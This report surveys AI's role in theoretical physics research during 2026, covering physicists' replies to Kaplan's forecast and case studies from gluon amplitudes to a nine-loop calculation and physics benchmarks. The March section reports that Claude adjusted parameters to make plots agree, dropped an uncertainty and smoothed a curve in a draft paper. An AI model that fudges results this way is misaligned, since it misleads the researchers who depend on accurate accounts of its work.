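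For years, people had told Cesarotti that particle physics was dead. She said that talented students and hiring committees had listened, which shrank the field and helped make the prediction come true. She didn't yet have a permanent job herself. Kaplan's forecast could have the same effect whether or not it is right, and his company, Anthropic, is one of the places people leave the field for. 周 gives the example of Yao Shunyu, who started a postdoc in theoretical physics at Berkeley in 2024 and left after two weeks to join Anthropic. About two-thirds of the company's first 15 or so employees had doctorates in physics.

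Adam Falkowski, a physicist in the column, did not share her doubts. He had predicted in 2012 that particle physics would slowly decay. He now studies scattering amplitudes and hoped that machine learning would bring very fast progress there, though as a tool for physicists rather than a replacement for them.

### What "replaced" could mean

The fullest early reply was *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, which Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on scattering amplitudes, published in February on his blog, 4gravitons. He claimed no special insight into the technology or Kaplan's motives, so he granted the technical claim and made it more precise. He supposed that an AI could reliably produce papers that physicists enjoy as much as Witten's, and for the same reasons, such as their insight, clarity and lack of errors. He argued that theorists would not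 lose their jobs as a result. In September, his *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) described how Claude had met a challenge he had set for AI companies.

Witten is retired, so dismissing him would save no salary, and he would probably go on writing. Funders have separate budgets for people and equipment, and they distribute posts according to what existing researchers find promising rather than trying to get the most research for their money. Universities want staff who can win grants, and an AI can't apply for one. Von Hippel expected some politicians and administrators to cite AI as a reason for cuts, but they could already do that with a consultant's report, without an AI at Witten's level.

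Permanent posts do change slowly. If careers last 35 years and theorists' ages are evenly spread, a three-year hiring freeze would shrink the permanent staff by less than a tenth through retirement. But much of the field consists of students and postdocs on short contracts, and we can learn little about them from von Hippel's example of Witten. A professor who can get a year's calculations from an AI may see no reason to hire a postdoc to do them, even if she has the budget. Someone in Cesarotti's position could lose her career this way without anyone dismissing her.

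Theorists might also keep their posts and hand most of their work to AI. Von Hippel found this more plausible, but expected it to happen unevenly. Physicists would adopt AI fastest where hiring committees and funders rewarded the papers it could write. Some subfields would ban it, and others would go through scandals first. By November 2026, some of the best-known theorists had begun giving some of their work to AI. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, found that Witten had credited Claude in recent papers and that Juan Maldacena used OpenAI's models for some calculations and literature searches.

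He also considered whether outsiders with money would fill the field with AI-written papers until physicists had nothing left that they wanted to do. He had done writing work for one such patron, whose foundation was trying to build an "AI Physicist". But he expected patrons to crowd out some subfields and ignore others, because they pay for topics they have heard of. He thought Kaplan might have a distorted view of how physics rewards merit. A student of someone as charismatic and brilliant as Arkani-Hamed could easily come to believe that universities simply hire whoever does the best research, even though physicists often can't agree on which research is best.

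A reader of 4gravitons pointed out that nobody had discussed the collider. Von Hippel replied that "AI will be building the collider" might be meant in the same sense as "physicists will build it", since physicists hire contractors to do the digging. But he thought Kaplan could well have had robots in mind. In the first case, AI would take over design and management. Governments would still have to approve the tunnel and pay for it, so plans made now would keep some of their value.

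Kaplan explained "replaced" by talking about papers and didn't mention salaries, grants or departments, so his forecast could come true without theorists losing their posts or patrons crowding anyone out. It comes closest to von Hippel's case of physicists who hand most of their work to AI, but "pretty autonomously" means more than heavy use. If a theorist picks the problem, has an AI do 500 pages of algebra and then decides what the answer means, AI has saved her a great deal of time but has not replaced her. If the AI also picks the problem and interprets the answer, and she only reads the finished paper, it has replaced her in Kaplan's sense, even if she keeps her job for another twenty years. Von Hippel's argument shows that universities may take a long time to react to such a change, but not that the change itself will be slow.

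## What AI did in theoretical physics during 2026, and what physicists said

In four well-documented cases from 2026, AI did theoretical physics at the level of professional research. In each case, people chose the problem and AI did most or all of the calculation. AI needed much less correction in the autumn than it had the winter before, although the problems differed too much for a reliable comparison.

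### February: a formula for gluon amplitudes

The first case came from scattering amplitudes, Kaplan's early research area. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) examined a family of amplitudes that physicists had often presumed to be zero. Two of the five authors worked for OpenAI.

A gluon's helicity is plus or minus, depending on whether it spins with or against its direction of motion. Parke and Taylor's short formula covers two minus gluons and any number of plus ones. If only one gluon is minus, a standard argument gives an amplitude of zero at tree level, the simplest approximation. A nonzero amplitude requires pairing each gluon's polarisation (the direction in which its field oscillates) with another polarisation or with a momentum. One can choose the polarisations so that no two pair up. The diagrams for *n* gluons supply at most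 *n* − 2 momenta, so at least two polarisations remain unpaired.

Guevara and colleagues showed that this choice is impossible when the momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. Real momenta in ordinary space-time can't do this without making the amplitude trivial, so the result concerns the mathematics of the theory and not anything a collider could measure. They worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons, where the answer already had 32 terms. For the special case of one minus gluon decaying into *n* − 1 plus gluons, GPT-5.2 Pro then conjectured a formula for any *n*:

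$$A_n = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(s_m + t_m\right)$$

Here *s<sub>m</sub>* and *t<sub>m</sub>* are each +1 or −1. *s<sub>m</sub>* depends on the momenta of gluons *m* and *m* + 1, and *t<sub>m</sub>* depends on the momentum of gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to *m*. Each bracket is therefore −2, 0 or 2, and the amplitude is −1, 0 or 1. For six gluons, four brackets replace the 32 terms.

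An internal OpenAI model proved the formula. The physicists checked it by hand with a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, and confirmed that the formula behaves correctly as one gluon's energy approaches zero. They did not report the cost. Other theorists have since discussed the result. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) includes nonzero half-collinear amplitudes in its discussion of why such amplitudes normally vanish.

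Parke and Taylor had guessed their formula in much the same way, but left the proof to others. In 2026, AI both guessed a formula and proved it. But it could make the guess only because physicists had already posed the problem and suspected that a simpler answer might exist.

### March: Claude as a second-year student

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer task in the last two weeks of December 2025. He released the resulting paper on 5 January, three weeks before Kaplan's forecast appeared in Quanta, and described the work in *Vibe physics* (2026), a guest post of 23 March. Anthropic published the post to help launch its science blog, which is a reason to read it with caution, but much of the post lists Claude's mistakes.

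When an electron and a positron collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists summarise its shape with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations fail at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a correct prediction there. He chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and check every step, as he would with a project for a second-year graduate student.

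He first asked several leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all failed. He then supervised Claude using only text prompts, without editing its files or pasting in his own calculations. Claude worked from a plan of 102 tasks and kept a written summary of each so that it could look up earlier results. After three days it had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

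The draft looked professional, but Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. For one plot it had dropped an uncertainty as too large and then smoothed the curve. The worst mistake was in the factorisation formula, which splits the calculation into parts that can be done separately. The rest of the paper depended on this formula, and Claude had copied it from a different physical system without changing it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm the error, but Claude fixed it after he told it which part to derive again. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, and in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

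The work took more than 110 drafts, 36 million tokens and over 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's own machine. He estimated that he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He called this a tenfold acceleration, though two weeks instead of three to five months is about 6 to 11 times faster. The work also needed an expert's constant attention, and a physicist who couldn't have done the calculation would probably have published the wrong formula.

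Schwartz concluded that models had reached the level of a second-year student. He projected, by what he called "blunt extrapolation", that they would reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc around March 2027. He thought a lack of research taste was holding them back, as Kaplan had also said in 2025. He didn't think creativity was the problem, since they produce plenty of ideas.

Schwartz doesn't mention Kaplan, but the postdoc-level model he expected in 2027 would be on track for Kaplan's forecast, which also requires work as good as Witten's by early 2029. Schwartz put AI that outperforms people in every domain about ten years away. He imagined theoretical physics surviving then as something like French literature, which people study because they enjoy it. He was using models for all of his research, usually on four or five projects at once. Most of his ambitious attempts failed,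 and he was not publishing a paper every two weeks.

### September: nine loops

In August, von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve an open problem in his old field, scattering amplitudes, using no more computing than an ordinary academic could afford. One problem he suggested was calculating a six-particle scattering amplitude to nine loops.

A loop is a closed path in one of the diagrams that physicists use to calculate an amplitude. The incoming and outgoing particles don't fix the momentum that flows around it, so the physicist must add up the contributions from every possible value. Each extra loop gives a finer correction and makes the calculation much harder. Most calculations stop at two or three loops. Theorists can go further in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of gluons, which they use to test methods. A group around Lance Dixon, of SLAC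 National Accelerator Laboratory and Stanford, went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Von Hippel co-authored the papers that reached five, six and seven loops.

Von Hippel explained in his guest post for Anthropic that he wanted a problem that was hard to compute because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. A model's good idea may show great ability, or it may be an easy idea that people had overlooked. He thought he could better judge how hard a computation was.

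Two physicists at Anthropic told him at the end of August that Claude had completed the nine-loop calculation. 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, reports that the physicists gave the model Fable 5.1 a one-sentence description of the problem and afterwards asked only for a progress report every few hours. Claude ran for several days and used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and his collaborators had developed. It works a little like a sudoku: one writes down every function that could be the answer, then uses physical requirements to eliminate candidates until only one is left.

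Claude did the calculation in two ways. One applied the bootstrap directly to the six-particle amplitude. The other started from a simpler quantity, called a form factor, and converted the result. According to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), the established version of the second method would have left 1.85 million unknowns, too many for the computer's memory. Claude used symmetries and a known relation between the form factor and the amplitude to reduce them to 76,000. The two calculations agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Each calculation cost $1,000 to $2,000, nearly all of it for running Claude. The direct calculation needed about $100 of ordinary computing.

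Dixon, who had been trying to reach nine loops himself since 2023, spent two weeks checking the answer and confirmed it. His check matters more than the favourable coverage on Anthropic's site, because he knew the problem better than almost anyone and the company had got there before him. Anthropic has also put the files online.

Von Hippel wrote on his blog, in *It Got to My Field* (2026), that the problem had a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers. He had wrongly expected that someone would need a new technique to avoid using huge amounts of computing power. Still, the result did not surprise him much, because he already thought the best scientific AI systems could follow such a recipe. He thought it showed little about whether AI can make a field-defining breakthrough, but a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do. Anthropic paid him for his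 time, at about the rate he would have earned from journalism. He had not seen the run's logs, but the public could use the same model, so he expected other scientists to discover any exaggeration quickly.

Another group, He Song of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two students, posted nine-loop results on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. They had calculated the symbol, which fixes the answer's main mathematical structure but leaves out some of the information in the full function. However, they had it for two kinds of six-particle amplitude, while Claude had calculated only one. They had devised a way to use the theory's symmetries at every step instead of only at the end, and GPT-6 helped with some of the tedious calculation. After long preparation, the nine-loop calculation took less than half a day. By 1 October, when China Science Daily interviewed He Song,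 the group had done ten loops in under a day.

A new human idea, worked out partly by AI, had therefore got further than an AI following the old recipe. Dixon saw the same limit in Claude's result. He called it a huge success that a model could carry out such a complicated recipe, but thought the more important moment would come when models proposed new physical principles before people did. He Song said that attention, scientific taste and judgment were now the scarce resources. In response to the worry that students will stop learning physics, he suggested letting them use AI but making them explain every step in their own words.

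Claude's mistakes in December had persisted because Schwartz's problem offered few automatic checks. The bootstrap offers many checks, since a wrong coefficient usually leads to a contradiction and a second method can confirm the result. The nine-loop calculation therefore supports Kaplan's view that models would manage longer tasks as they got better at catching their own errors, at least where errors are easy to catch.

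### October: fifty unpublished problems

Three cases that people selected because they worked can't show how often AI succeeds. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, set out to measure this after giving a model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. The resulting test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), has 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics, including five on scattering amplitudes. Raju coordinated it with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind.

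A leading specialist could solve a typical problem in about a day without AI. Many of the problems were variations on published calculations. One involves adapting the equations for a five-dimensional black hole to four dimensions and solving them numerically, while correctly handling the points where they become singular. Raju, an author of the original calculation, needed about a day to solve it. Contributors did not offer their important open problems, which they preferred to publish. Chandra and colleagues called the collection "turn-the-crank" research, the kind that often serves as a graduate student's first project.

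Each AI system received the problem without hints. A computer compared each system's final answer with the expert's. The researchers ran the set once with web search and once without. The costs below are based on the companies' standard prices.

| System | Solved with web search | Solved without web search | Average cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
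| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra's score was lower at first. Kagan-Kans reports that the researchers showed it the experts' solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts looked again, found subtle errors in their own work, and arrived at Astra's answers. The one problem Astra did miss required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other system solved it either.

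Each system was run only once, so small differences in score mean little. Some contributors had also used AI to solve their own problems, so a model's developer might conceivably have seen an answer. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a score of 49 out of 50. Raju has no plans for a second version because "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do".

On the black-hole problem, the weaker models, Gemini and GLM, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Claude had made a similar mistake in December, when it copied a formula from the wrong system, and Natelson had worried about this kind of mistake in 2024. But Astra solved the problem, so the weakness is at least not inherent to language models.

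Chandra and colleagues nevertheless thought that AI could not yet do physics research by itself. A physicist has to construct a theory, ask the right question about it, and turn the question into a calculation before there is anything to grade. In their experience, models asked for new problems concentrated on details that people would find dull. The models were also bad at switching from a problem that proved too hard to an easier one that was just as interesting. They said they could not quantify these impressions. They also noted that AI working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although it had solved major open problems in mathematics.

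*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a November test with 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research, comes closer to measuring the missing steps. The AI has to review the literature, plan the research, carry it out and write the paper. The best of 26 set-ups passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. A manual review of the leading systems' attempts attributed their failures mainly to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and much less to gaps in knowledge or mistakes in execution. The tasks include computational and experimental physics, and an attempt has to meet every essential requirement to pass, so the gap between 98% and 27% does not reflect judgment alone. Still, a system that passes 27% of its attempts is far from producing the largely autonomous papers that Kaplan described.

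### What counts as a result

On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory of gluons without quarks, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory has a "mass gap" (a minimum mass for its particles), was still open in late November.

Although a computer can verify a proof like this line by line, it can't verify that a new theory describes nature. *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026) discusses a paper from 25 November in which a physicist claimed a quantum theory of gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief executive and its president both shared the paper. Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on a competing approach, had Claude list the known obstacles to theories of this type and compare the paper with them. Claude listed 21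 obstacles and found that the paper overcame a minor one, avoided seven, got past six only by making assumptions, and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check all of Claude's work, but he knew the subject well enough to be confident that the paper had not established its claims. He expects AI to reach quantum gravity eventually, but he expects more false alarms first.

If AI can write such papers faster than physicists can evaluate them, checking will take up more of a theorist's time. AI can also help with the checking. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty answers in Raju's test, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra examine one of his old papers every day, and that it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. He keeps AI agents running almost around the clock, using a free subscription from OpenAI.

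Maldacena said that physicists increasingly use AI for calculations that used to be "maybe too long". Kaplan had predicted that AI would write papers as good as Witten's. So far, Witten has written his papers himself and credited Claude for its help.

Few of these physicists were talking about Kaplan. Von Hippel had answered him by name in February, but his comments on the nine-loop calculation were about AI in general, and so were the comments from Schwartz, Raju's team and Oppenheim. They had different reasons for testing or using AI, and most had no forecast to defend. But they agreed that AI could already do calculations that used to take an expert days or months, and that people still had to decide which calculations were worth doing.
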